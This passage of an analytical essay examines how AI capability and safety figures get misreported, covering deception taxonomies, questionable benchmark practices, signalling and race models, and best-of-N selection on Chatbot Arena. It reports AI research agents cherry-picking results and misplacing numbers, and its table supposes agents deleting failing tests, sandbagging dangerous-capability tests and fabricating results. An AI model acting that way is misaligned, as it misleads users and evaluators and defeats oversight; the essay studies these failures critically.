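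Chen and colleagues pair the two directions more neatly, describing bluffing as exaggerating one's abilities and sandbagging as deliberately underperforming. Their own classification has three classes, ordered by how hard the deception is to detect. The first and most visible is misleading words and actions. The second is distortion inside the model's reasoning, as when its explanation differs from the process that produced its answer. The third is manipulation of the surroundings, such as colluding with other agents or gaming an evaluation. This ordering helps someone designing a monitor, but it gives little information about how a number came to be wrong, and most misreported figures would fall into the first class.

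### What the existing tests look for

Shi and colleagues used their grid to code 50 benchmarks that test models for some form of deception. By their count, all 50 test fabrication and 18% test omission. Only three touch on pragmatic distortion, and none makes it the main subject. The three are WOLF, a hidden-role game played by models; ELEPHANT, which measures how readily models endorse users' flattering views of themselves; and PersuSafety, which covers unethical persuasion.

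The paper's benchmark-by-benchmark coding differs slightly from these totals, but not enough to affect the conclusion. It lists omission as the only mechanism for AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, so 49 of the 50 benchmarks test fabrication. Ten, or 20%, include omission.

The same coding is more lopsided for declared capabilities. All seven benchmarks in that row test fabrication, one also tests omission, and none tests pragmatic distortion. Across the whole survey, 76% of the benchmarks concern deception of users and only 16% concern deception of evaluators, though four of the seven capability benchmarks concern evaluators.

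The imbalance has a practical reason, which is that fabrication is easier to test for. A test of fabrication needs only the right answer. To test for omission, the designer has to decide what the model should have mentioned, and to test for pragmatic distortion, what a reader would infer. Shi and colleagues suggest that a strategically deceptive system may prefer statements that are true but misleading, because fact-checking doesn't catch them. Fact-checking would also miss a misleading launch post in which every number is accurate. The survey counts benchmarks, not misreports, so it shows what researchers had looked for by April 2026 but not which mechanism is the most common.

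### Questionable research practices

Psychologists call research conduct "questionable research practices" when it is bad but falls short of fraud. Machine-learning researchers have listed 44 such practices in their own field (43 in another version), focusing mainly on language models and public benchmarks. Ten of the 44, such as hiding the settings under which a model ran, mainly keep outsiders from reproducing or checking a result. Two amplify the effect of other practices, and the remaining 32 fall into three families.

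**Contamination** is any influence of test material on a model's development. The blatant form is training on the test questions, which can happen by accident when a developer collects web text that includes them. In a subtler form, someone rewords the questions before training on them, so that a search for the originals finds nothing. A developer can also contaminate a model without exposing it to the questions, by reusing design choices from an earlier model that was exposed to them.

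**Cherry-picking** is choosing among runs and configurations to make a model look good, either on its own or compared with its competitors. The list distinguishes "hacking" from "nerfing". Hacking means choosing the shared conditions of a comparison after seeing the results, such as by trying several harnesses and keeping one where one's own model wins. Nerfing means weakening the competitor, such as by spending a week on prompts for one's own model and an hour on the rival's.

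The third family is called **misreporting**. The term is much narrower here than in its broad sense, which covers any figure that leaves its audience with a wrong value. Here it means misleading descriptions of a model or its results: publishing a score from a single run without error bars, understating the model's size, not publishing negative results, or claiming that a model can "reason" because it did well on one narrow test. Fabricating results also belongs to this family, but the list includes it only for completeness.

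The argument for treating these practices as something less than fraud is that an evaluation involves many free choices. Researchers must choose the benchmark, the prompt, the number of attempts and the method of averaging, and no theory dictates the answers. They can raise the score through any of these choices without realising it. The list marks 26 of the 44 practices as plausibly accidental, including eight of the ten kinds of contamination and five of the ten kinds of cherry-picking. On a more charitable view, a company that trains on test-like questions because its customers ask similar ones may be improving its product. It goes wrong when it presents the resulting score as scientific evidence of general ability.

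I think the first argument is weaker for individual cases than it may appear. "Short of fraud" describes the practice in general, but particular instances can be worse. One of the ten kinds of contamination is obtaining the private answers to a test, and a developer that did this to raise money would have trouble calling it merely questionable. The list covers what could make a score spurious and doesn't estimate how often this happens, so its length doesn't show that such conduct is widespread.

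AI systems now run experiments and write papers themselves, so they can commit some of the same practices. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems of this kind, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, so that neither system could have met it in training, and looked for four faults:

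- **Choice of benchmark.** Each system had to pick four datasets out of 20, seeing only a random name and the best previous score for each. The systems tended to pick those with high previous scores, which were the easy ones, or simply the first few in the list.
- **Leakage of test data.** Neither system looked at the test data during training. Both sometimes made up their own data or used only part of what they had, and didn't mention it in the paper.
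- **Misuse of metrics.** There was no evidence that they picked metrics for being favourable. However, they sometimes replaced the metric the user had asked for, and the order in which the task listed the metrics affected their choice.
- **Selection after the fact.** Both systems chose which experiments to report with a scoring step that could see the test results. It favoured experiments that did well on the test, even when their training or validation results were poor.

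The last fault is ordinary cherry-picking built into the software. The second involves no contamination of the usual kind, but it still misleads readers about what the score measures.

### One table for developers and AI systems

A contaminated test or a hand-picked result becomes a misreport only when the audience infers a wrong value from it because nobody disclosed the contamination or selection. In principle, full reporting would keep every practice on the list from misleading the audience, but the record of a modern training process is too large for most readers to analyse, and developers seldom disclose their training data. A useful classification therefore has to separate what the reporter altered from how the audience was misled.

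A reporter can alter four things. The first is the *selection of results*, when the reporter withholds some of them. The second is the *test or its conditions*, including the questions, the model's exposure to them, the harness and the time limit. The third is the *definition* of a term, so that the number is right in one sense of the term while the audience assumes another. The fourth is the *statement itself*, which is then false in any reasonable sense.

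The direction of a misreport depends on the reporting gap. A figure is overstated if *r* is greater than *m* and understated if *r* is smaller. Direction alone does not determine whether a misreport is flattering, because a laboratory that understates how often its model gives dangerous answers makes the model look better.

All the examples in the table are invented. The audience and the mechanism stand in brackets after each.

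| What the reporter altered | Reporter | Overstated | Understated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of results | Developer | A laboratory tests a model on 12 benchmarks and averages only its best four into an "overall score" (customers; omission) | A laboratory sends a regulator only its weakest runs on a biology test, to stay below a threshold (regulators; omission) |
| | AI system | An agent trains a program five times and reports only the best result (users; omission) | Asked for a sample of its work, a model submits only its failed attempts (evaluators; omission) |
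| Test or its conditions | Developer | A laboratory trains on the test questions and publishes the score without saying so (customers; omission) | A laboratory tests for hacking ability with the model's tools switched off, and doesn't mention it (regulators; omission) |
| | AI system | A coding agent deletes the tests that fail, then reports that 100% pass (users; omission) | A model recognises a test of dangerous skills and answers wrongly on purpose (evaluators; fabrication) |
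| Definition | Developer | A company counts everyone who ever opened an account as a "user", and explains this in an endnote (investors; pragmatic distortion) | A headline gives the price of the final training run as what the model "cost", and the appendix gives the rest (rivals; pragmatic distortion) |
| | AI system | An agent says it solved 90% of the problems, having counted partial answers, as its log explains (users; pragmatic distortion) | A model says it can solve few chemistry problems "unaided", and notes further down that it counts a calculator as aid (evaluators; pragmatic distortion) |
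| Statement itself | Developer | A sales director changes an annualised revenue rate from $40 million to $60 million (investors; fabrication) | A laboratory records 30 dangerous answers in a safety test and reports three (regulators; fabrication) |
| | AI system | An agent reports 96% accuracy for an experiment it never ran (users; fabrication) | An agent tells a competitor's agent that it has two machines free when it has ten (rivals; fabrication) |

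The boundary between omission and pragmatic distortion needs a rule because Shi and colleagues count selective emphasis as distortion, and nearly every omission emphasises something. The table classifies a misreport as an omission if the audience has no way to find the missing fact, and as a pragmatic distortion if the reporter disclosed the fact but framed the figure so that readers would probably overlook it. If a laboratory moves withheld bad results into an appendix but keeps the same selective headline, the mechanism changes from omission to pragmatic distortion.

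The same alteration can also work through different mechanisms. A laboratory that trained its model on the test questions commits an omission if it doesn't disclose this, and a fabrication if it claims the model had never seen them.

The three families of questionable practices fit the table fairly well. Contamination belongs in the rows for the test or its conditions. Cherry-picking can be selection of a result, as when someone tries five harnesses and publishes the best score, or a change to the conditions, as when someone always uses an unusually generous harness. Misreporting in the narrow sense mostly belongs under the definition or the statement itself, though leaving negative results unpublished is selection. Weakening a rival's model needs two entries because it understates the rival's score and overstates one's own lead.

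In practice, the fabrication cells can include both invented numbers and real numbers reported as something else. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numbers in 18 papers written by AI research agents and found 53 claims that the agents' files did not support. For 47 of the 53, the number was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. In one paper, the agent reported the result of a single run as the average of three. In another, it reported a computation time of 1.57 seconds as a multiplier of 1.57. The sample included extra claims that an automatic checker had certified. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported claims used misplaced numbers. The estimate comes from one benchmark and a small number of errors.

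On Shi and colleagues' grid, a misplaced number presumably counts as fabrication, because the paper's claim is false. But nobody invented the number, so an auditor who expects invented numbers will use the wrong check. That auditor would probably check whether the reported value appears anywhere in the agent's files, and in this study that check accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported claims.

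Using the table requires knowing what the reporter did, which is often unclear from the finished document. Luo and colleagues had a language model audit papers by AI systems for the four faults they had identified. Its verdicts were right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

The table sorts misreports by form, so even a correctly classified one may be deliberate, careless or innocent. The remaining six unsupported numbers in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' sample look invented because they had no source in the files. The researchers decline to call them fabricated, since an agent may compute a value without saving it, and some of the six came from earlier publications. A system that replaces the metric its user asked for resembles a company shifting a definition to suit itself, but a search for flattering numbers is a poor explanation when the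 system's choice depends on the order of a list. The endnote that redefines "user" contains no false statement, yet it may be the most carefully planned entry in the table.

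## Why competition rewards misreporting

A developer that misreports a figure risks being exposed by a rival, a customer or one of its own engineers. The risk can still be worth taking if the figure brings in enough money or holds a competitor back for long enough. Economists and political scientists worked out much of the theory of such choices by studying wars, stock tips and company accounts, before anyone published benchmark scores for language models.

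### Why rivals cannot simply tell each other the truth

War harms both sides, so both would usually have preferred some settlement to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders fail to reach one. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 100 to each of them. A would win a war 70% of the time, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting itself. A can expect 60 from a war and B can expect 20, so any division that gives A between 60 and 80 is better for both. But if B believes that A would win only 40% of the time, B expects 50 from fighting and won't let A have more than 50. A expects more than that from a war, so it refuses and they fight.

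These invented numbers show why Fearon thinks ignorance alone cannot explain the war. A could tell B how strong it is, but B has no reason to believe it, because a weak A would also claim to be strong to get a better deal. Fearon's explanation therefore combines private information about strength or resolve with an incentive to misrepresent it.

He also gives an explanation that involves no misrepresentation. Two states may know each other's strength perfectly and still fail to agree, because one would later have reason to break the agreement. Honest figures would therefore remove only one obstacle to a deal. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both explanations to states competing to build superintelligence and gives more weight to the fear of broken agreements.

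Competition between AI companies is more likely to lead to a rushed release than to a war. Two companies might both prefer to spend six more months on testing, but each fears that the other is about to launch. Each could announce how far along it is, but would be tempted to say whatever would make the other wait.

### What an unverifiable claim can convey

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the reporter's interests differ from the audience's, such a message can at best convey a range in which the truth lies.

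A standard textbook case shows why competition rewards misreporting. A laboratory knows what share of a customer's tasks its model can do, and the customer knows only that every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The customer wants to spend $1,000 for each percentage point of that share. The laboratory wants the customer to spend as if the share were 10 points higher, but no more, because a badly disappointed customer will cancel. Each side is worse off the further the spending is from its preferred amount.

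The customer can't believe exact figures, because if it did, a laboratory at 30% would claim 40%. But it can believe a rough claim, such as "low" for a share under 30% and "high" for a share over 30%. A customer who hears "low" spends $15,000, the right amount on average for that range, and one who hears "high" spends $65,000. A laboratory at exactly 30% would like $40,000, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching. Laboratories below 30% prefer to say "low", and those above prefer to say "high". In this example, no finer division is credible. If the laboratory wanted the customer to overestimate by 25 points or more, even this rough claim would fail, and what the laboratory said would carry no information, which economists call babbling.

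Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. When the reporter and the audience want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the reporter reveals everything. When one side's gain is the other's loss, no equilibrium is worth more to either side than babbling, in which reports carry no information. A laboratory and its customer are in between, since both want the product to work. Two laboratories bidding for one contract are close to pure opposition, so neither should expect to learn much from what the other says about itself.

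Lying usually has a downside for the liar, however. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies a reporter who loses more the further a claim is from the truth. The loss may come from penalties after random audits, the work of falsifying accounts, or a dislike of lying. In the equilibria he describes, almost every reporter exaggerates, and the audience allows for it. If laboratories generally add 8 points, customers subtract 8, so a laboratory whose model solves 70% of its tasks has to report 78% for customers to reach the right number. If it reported 70%, they would conclude 62%.

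The reporting gap here is 8 points, but customers aren't misled because they know how much to subtract. Kartik describes related models in which some of the audience take every claim literally, and claims are inflated there too. In such a market, an experienced buyer would discount the 78% while a newcomer would believe it. A laboratory that disliked the practice would still be at a disadvantage if it alone stopped, because experienced buyers would keep subtracting from its reported score.

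Stronger deterrents to lying reduce exaggeration but don't quite eliminate it. A score cannot exceed 100%, so reporters near the top run out of room to inflate, and several of them make the same highest claims. In Kartik's model, the audience can tell weak reporters apart but not the strongest ones. This loses the distinctions that buyers comparing leading AI models would find most useful.

### Why silence is bad news, and when it isn't

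Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, studied verifiable disclosure, in which reporters can withhold a figure but cannot falsify it. The result is almost the opposite of babbling. Suppose an outside body certifies each laboratory's score, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each laboratory decides whether to publish its certificate. If customers assumed that a silent laboratory was average, at 50, every laboratory above 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so every laboratory above 25 would publish, and the average would fall again. This process, known as unravelling, stops only when customers treat silence as the worst possible score, so laboratories end up revealing even bad results.

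Unravelling requires customers to know that a silent laboratory has a score to hide. Suppose half of all laboratories have never taken the test, for reasons unrelated to quality. Customers then give a silent laboratory some benefit of the doubt, because it might be untested. With the same range of scores, laboratories above about 41 publish and those below stay silent, and customers rate every silent laboratory at about 41 because they can't tell the weak ones from the untested ones. AI developers can often withhold a score without arousing suspicion, since their launch posts have so few benchmarks in common that a missing score is normal. Models of leaderboard entry include a similar gap in what the audience sees, because a developer can test several versions in private and submit one.

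Publishing can also itself harm a developer, for instance by showing rivals which problems it has solved. If that harm were equivalent to losing 10 points, laboratories scoring below 20 would stay silent, and customers would rate them at 10. Silence also doesn't hurt a developer if its customers never notice that a score is missing, and many readers of a launch post presumably don't notice.

Unravelling is also weaker when audiences who want different things see the same figure. A high score on a test of hacking ability may impress customers but also lead a regulator to impose stricter rules. Strong and weak developers then both have a reason to withhold their scores, so an outsider can't tell whether a withheld score is high or low.

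A rule can penalise silence even when the other party's inferences do not. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) describes an experiment in which two AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 play a trader and a risk manager. The trader proposes a deal and may attach structured claims that the risk manager can check, such as whether the risk is within an agreed limit. In doubtful cases, the risk manager rejects any proposal without such claims. Silent proposals in these cases mostly failed, while structured claims allowed deals to go through and kept approvals of bad ones low. However, the experiment drew its doubtful cases from deals that complied with the limits, so the rejections turned away acceptable deals.

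### What rivals do with the information

Customers use a capability figure to decide what to buy. Rivals use it to decide how fast to go and how much safety work to skip. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model two states racing to build a dangerous technology, such as a powerful AI system. Each state has a capability *x* and chooses a level of safety effort *s* between 0 and 1. Safety effort slows it down, so its performance in the race is

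*k* = *x* − *s*.

The state with the higher *k* is more likely to win but not certain to. If its lead in performance is *d*, its chance of winning is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With *m* = 5 and a lead of 0.2, *md* is 1 and the chance is 73%. The same lead gives 55% when *m* is 1 and 98% when *m* is 20. Decisiveness tends to be low early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear.

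The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe victory by the rival is worth 1 − *η*, where *η* measures enmity. A state's expected payoff is therefore its chance of winning times its own *s*, plus the rival's chance of winning times the rival's *s* times (1 − *η*).

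If two states of equal capability each choose a safety level of 0.6, with *η* = 0.9, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.33. If one of them cuts its safety to 0.4, it gains a lead of 0.2. With *m* = 5, its expected payoff falls to 0.31 because the better chance of winning does not make up for the extra danger. With *m* = 10, its chance of winning rises to 88% and its expected payoff rises to 0.36.

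Emery-Xu and colleagues then compare what happens when neither state knows any capability, when each knows only its own, and when both capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. When each state knows only its own capability, most of the danger comes from weak states, which take risks because they expect the other to be stronger. In the simulation with *η* = 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. The race with *m* = 5 is just below that threshold.

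In an earlier model, published in 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggested that public knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous when enmity is high. They assumed that the state with the best performance always wins, which corresponds to unlimited *m*. Emery-Xu and colleagues reproduce the result in that limit but find that it doesn't hold for less decisive races. The argument for secrecy is therefore much narrower than it seemed, though it applies near the end of a race, when the danger is greatest.

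States in this model cannot send messages, true or false. Nature decides what each state knows, so any conclusion about lying is an extension of the model and not one of its results. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure and spying to later work. Their historical examples nevertheless include a lie by the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who declared in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme secret until it dismantled the weapons around 1990, and its secrecy set off no race.

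The equations allow a rough estimate of what a state could gain by lying. Suppose the race is perfectly decisive, *η* is 0.5, and the two states are equally capable. If both know this, each cuts its safety to zero and the race ends in disaster. Now suppose one state falsely claims to be 0.4 behind and the other believes it. The believer chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the liar can win with anything slightly lower, for a payoff of almost 0.8. If the liar claims to be 0.4 ahead instead, the believer chooses 0.4, and the liar's payoff is almost 0.4. Both lies give the liar a better result than the truth, and feigning weakness yields about twice the payoff of feigning strength.

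Both lies make the race safer in this calculation, but a rival who understood the incentive to lie wouldn't believe either of them, so the two states' claims would again be cheap talk. The calculation also leaves out customers and investors, who reward strength, and it assumes that a state which thinks it is well behind will become more cautious. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that assumption, though its findings on race position came from exploratory analyses of a short, stylised contest. Khrushchev's bluff also led the United States to compete harder.

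### Warnings that sound like tactics

A developer can also misreport danger. If a developer finds signs that the next generation of models will be hard to control, it may want its rivals to slow down, for their sake as well as its own. But if it is losing its lead, its rivals will notice that a slower race also benefits it. Their suspicion comes easily because, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) points out, AI companies have warned of extraordinary dangers for years while their business grew.

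*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two competing laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each laboratory decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. In the model, a laboratory that discloses evidence selectively to make a warning sound more severe can undermine trust in the evidence the two share.

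Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous, and that a warning test raises an alarm for half of all dangerous models and one in ten harmless ones. If the laboratory ran one test and got an alarm, the rival should raise its estimate to 56%. If the laboratory ran ten independent tests and mentions only one alarm, the rival should raise it only to 28%, because ten tests on a harmless model will produce at least one false alarm about 65% of the time. A rival who doesn't know how many tests were run must allow for both possibilities, so a laboratory that ran a single test and reported it honestly will persuade its rival less than it should.

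In the model, rivals also find a warning most credible when they are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves. A laboratory that will have a similar AI system next month can run the same test then and expose a false warning, so the sender has little reason to try one. A laboratory two years behind has to take the warning on trust. In the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, however, rivals close enough to confirm each other's warnings also have the strongest reason to cut safety when the race is highly decisive.

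Even a warning that everyone believes may not lead laboratories to act together. In the early-warning model, laboratories fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and compelling evidence fails to trigger joint action. The abstract calls this a hysteresis trap. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about actual accidents. In its model, a limited disaster makes the players more worried, but if the winner takes everything, the pressure to move first remains until something changes the payoffs, such as legal liability for the harm. A laboratory that exaggerates a danger may therefore lose credibility without slowing anyone down.

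### How likely detection has to be

Audits and penalties can turn cheap talk into a claim worth believing. Bańka and Chudziak, whose trader and risk manager appeared above, also set out a simple condition for when misreporting stops paying. Let *V* be what the reporter gains if the audience accepts a false report, *L* what the reporter loses if someone detects it, and *p* the probability of detection. Producing a report also costs something, *C*(false) for a false one and *C*(honest) for an honest one. The expected payoff from misreporting is

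(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* − *C*(false).

An honest reporter with a bad result gets no deal and pays only for the report, so the payoff is −*C*(honest). Honesty is at least as good when

*p*(*V* + *L*) ≥ *V* + *C*(honest) − *C*(false).

Bańka and Chudziak's final inequality reverses the two costs, which doesn't follow from their payoffs. When the costs are equal, the order makes no difference. If *V* is 10 and *L* is 40, then 50*p* must be at least 10, so the probability of detection must be at least 20%. At exactly 20%, the reporter's expected gain and expected loss are both 8.

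An honest evaluation often costs more than an invented one, which raises the detection rate needed to deter misreporting. If it costs 3 more, the required rate rises to 26%. The stakes matter more: if a funding round raises *V* from 10 to 100 while the penalty stays at 40 and the costs are equal, the required rate is 71%. If a reporter who is caught loses nothing but the deal, detection must be certain to deter misreporting.

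The probability *p* combines the chance that someone checks with the chance that the check finds the problem. In the experiment, a report contains four kinds of checkable claim. An auditor who checks one at random in every report will find a single false claim 25% of the time, which is enough when *V* is 10 and the penalty *L* is 40. If the auditor checks only half the reports, detection falls to 12.5%, and the penalty would have to rise to 70.

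The condition is a calculation about one reporter's choice, and Bańka and Chudziak do not present it as a full account of how both sides would behave. Their experiment also supports it less than it might seem to. Bad approvals stayed low at every audit intensity they tried, which is encouraging for structured claims but makes it hard to conclude that the audits deterred anyone.

Competition affects both sides of the inequality. It raises *V*, because when several models are nearly equal, a few extra points may decide who gets the contract. It can also raise *p*, because rivals have the skill and the motive to rerun one another's tests. When a model is released and the benchmark is public, competition may well make a crude lie too risky to be worthwhile. Rivals are much less able to check a training cost, an internal safety test or a private company's revenue, because they can't see the evidence.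 They also have no reason to expose an exaggeration that they all make.

### Detection that comes too late

Even certain detection may fail to deter if it takes too long. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The knowledge needed to keep AI safe advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Once the leading firm's capability passes the safe level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They avoid it by pacing, with both advancing at speed *g*.

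A firm is tempted to break pace because its profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate *β*. In one version of the model, a rival sees a firm's progress only at deployment, after a fixed lag. A firm that starts racing in secret therefore builds a hidden lead equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − *g*. If *g* is 0.5 and the lag is six months, the lead is worth three months of development at full speed. The rival can start racing once it notices, but it can't close the gap.

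Whether the lag matters depends on how dangerous racing is. If the risk is low, joint pacing fails whatever the lag, because both firms would rather race. If the risk is high enough, joint pacing can hold whatever the lag, because a firm wouldn't want to race even in secret. At intermediate risk, it can hold only if the lag is below a critical length.

Suppose the disaster rate is a constant 0.75 above the safe level, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations. Pacing is then worth 0.400 to each firm. Racing is worth 0.364 to a firm whose rival notices at once and 0.444 to one whose rival never notices. Racing and pacing are worth the same if the rival takes about 0.27 units of time to notice, so pacing can survive a shorter delay but not a longer one. The unit of time is arbitrary, so the example doesn't show how many months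 of delay real companies could tolerate.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through independent evaluators inside the company. That would shorten the lag, but it wouldn't guarantee restraint, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. Firms don't lie in this model either, but a firm that gave its evaluators a low figure for its best internal model would lengthen the lag. This makes understatement more tempting than overstatement under an agreement to slow down.

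This favourable view of transparency seems to conflict with the finding that public information can make a decisive race more dangerous, but the models differ in what a rival can do with the information. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each side sets its safety level once, so learning that the other is close can only change how much it cuts safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep responding to each other, and a firm may hold back because it knows its rival would see it speed up and would speed up too.

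Publishing the research itself would go further than publishing a score. In Gan's model (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026), laboratories that all release their capability findings at once slow to the pace they would have chosen together, since none can get ahead. In an illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories take 18 months to pass through a period of rapid AI progress, and a common rule on research would extend that to 69 months. Restraint by one laboratory does not slow the race, because the others gain as much as before from speeding up. An accurate figure from one developer may similarly do little unless its rivals must report too.

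### Who gains from which error

A developer usually has several audiences, and a score that attracts investors may alarm a regulator and spur on a rival. The same firm can therefore have reasons to overstate a figure in a sales meeting and understate it in a filing. The entries below are inferences from the models and cases above. They describe motives, which are not evidence that anyone acted on them.

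| Figure and direction | Who gains, and how | Audience | What works against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability overstated | A developer wins sales or raises capital | Customers and investors | Buyers discount the claim, or a rival reruns the test |
| Capability overstated | A state or developer gets a better bargain or discourages a competitor | Rivals | The rival may speed up, as the United States did after Khrushchev's bluff |
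| Capability understated | A state or developer avoids provoking a race, as South Africa did by keeping its programme secret | Rivals | It loses the customers, capital or deterrence that strength would bring |
| Capability understated | A developer stays below a threshold for stricter rules, or hides that it is breaking a joint slowdown | Regulators, evaluators and partners in the slowdown | Evaluators inside the company, and the eventual release of the model |
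| Safety overstated | A developer releases sooner and with fewer restrictions | Regulators and customers | Failures after release, and outside tests |
| Safety understated | A competitor makes another developer's model look risky | Customers and regulators | The other developer can publish its own evidence |
| Danger of the technology overstated | A leading developer slows its rivals, or obtains rules that protect established firms | Rivals and regulators | Rivals suspect a tactic and discount later warnings |
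| Danger of the technology understated | A developer that is behind avoids a pause that would fix its position | Regulators and the public | Accidents, and warnings that others can verify |

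## Publishing only the best result

If a developer tests a model several times, or tests several versions of it, and publishes only the highest score, that score will usually overstate the model's ability, even though it is real. The size of the overstatement depends on how many scores there were and how much they varied.

### What the best of several scores adds

Suppose a model's true rating is *μ*, and each test returns *μ* plus normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. On average, a single score equals *μ*, but the highest of several scores is above it.

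With two tests, the higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the distance between them. Over many repetitions, the average of the two scores is *μ*, so the average gain from publishing the higher one is half the average distance. If the noise is normal, the two scores lie 2*σ*/√π apart on average, so the gain is *σ*/√π, or about 0.56*σ*.

For *N* independent tests, let Φ(*z*) be the probability that one score falls less than *z* standard deviations above *μ*. The best score falls below that point only if all *N* scores do, which has probability Φ(*z*)^*N*. Averaging over this distribution gives

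expected best score = *μ* + *c*(*N*) × *σ*,

where *c*(*N*) = *N* ∫ *z* *φ*(*z*) Φ(*z*)^(*N* − 1) d*z* and *φ*(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*. The constant *c*(*N*) depends only on the number of tests. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the gains are:

| Number of tests | *c*(*N*) | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
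| 20 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 |

Publishing the best of ten tests adds about 15 points to the score with no improvement in the model. Most of the gain comes from the first few tests, and going from 10 to 20 adds only three more points.

The same formula applies to the laboratory that reported 78% for a model with a true rate of 70%. On 100 tasks, the model's score has a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so the best of 20 independent runs averages about 78%. If all the runs use the same 100 questions, the gain is smaller, because only the model's own randomness varies between them. Economists call this effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the company that most overestimates the value of an oil field tends to win.

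Disclosing *N* removes the false impression. Suppose the developer writes that 1,215 was the best of 10 tests, and that scores usually vary by 10 points. A reader can subtract 15 to get 1,200, which is right on average. The corrected figure is more precise than a single score, because the best of 10 varies by only about 6 points from one set of tests to the next. A reader who doesn't know *N* can't tell whether to subtract nothing or 20 points. Publishing all 10 scores would be simpler, since anyone could average them.

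The calculation changes if the developer tests 10 different versions, because the best score may then belong to a better model. Suppose the versions' true ratings also vary with a standard deviation of 10. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of about 14, and the best of 10 exceeds the average by about 22 points. On average, half of that lead is real and half is luck, so the developer has picked a better-than-average version but published a score about 11 points too high.

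### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case comes from LMArena's leaderboard Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors compare models and vote without seeing which models they are. The leaderboard fits ratings to these votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each model a strength and predicts how often it will beat each of the others. Developers can enter unreleased models under codenames, see their scores in private, and decide which model to release.

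In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 votes from the site between January and March 2025 to identify the models behind the codenames. In March alone, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, they counted 27 private variants from Meta. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had 10 private variants on the main leaderboard, the small company Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

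Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. LMArena did not dispute the count of 27 in its reply. But Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so the count shows only that Meta had the opportunity to publish a variant that scored well by luck. They also point to rapid changes at the top of the leaderboard in November 2024, when a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. They think this would be unlikely unless developers were testing several variants at once. That inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

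In simulations, a weaker family of models that is privately tested many times can rank above a stronger family that gets a single entry. For instance, suppose the noise in each measured rating has a standard deviation of 10 points. If a model with a true rating of 1,195 gets 10 tries, its best score will average about 1,210, while a model with a true rating of 1,205 and one try will average 1,205.

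The size of the effect is less certain. Singh and colleagues give about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, which can't both be right for the same simulation. If the scores are normally distributed, the first figure requires a standard deviation of 65 points and the second requires 27. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the plot behind the larger claim used a spread that the researchers picked arbitrarily and that had nothing to do with the leaderboard's data. The objection is sound, because the size of the effect depends almost entirely on the spread.

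#### Two entries for one model

Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the real leaderboard. They submitted the same model, Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, under two codenames without telling LMArena that the entries were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

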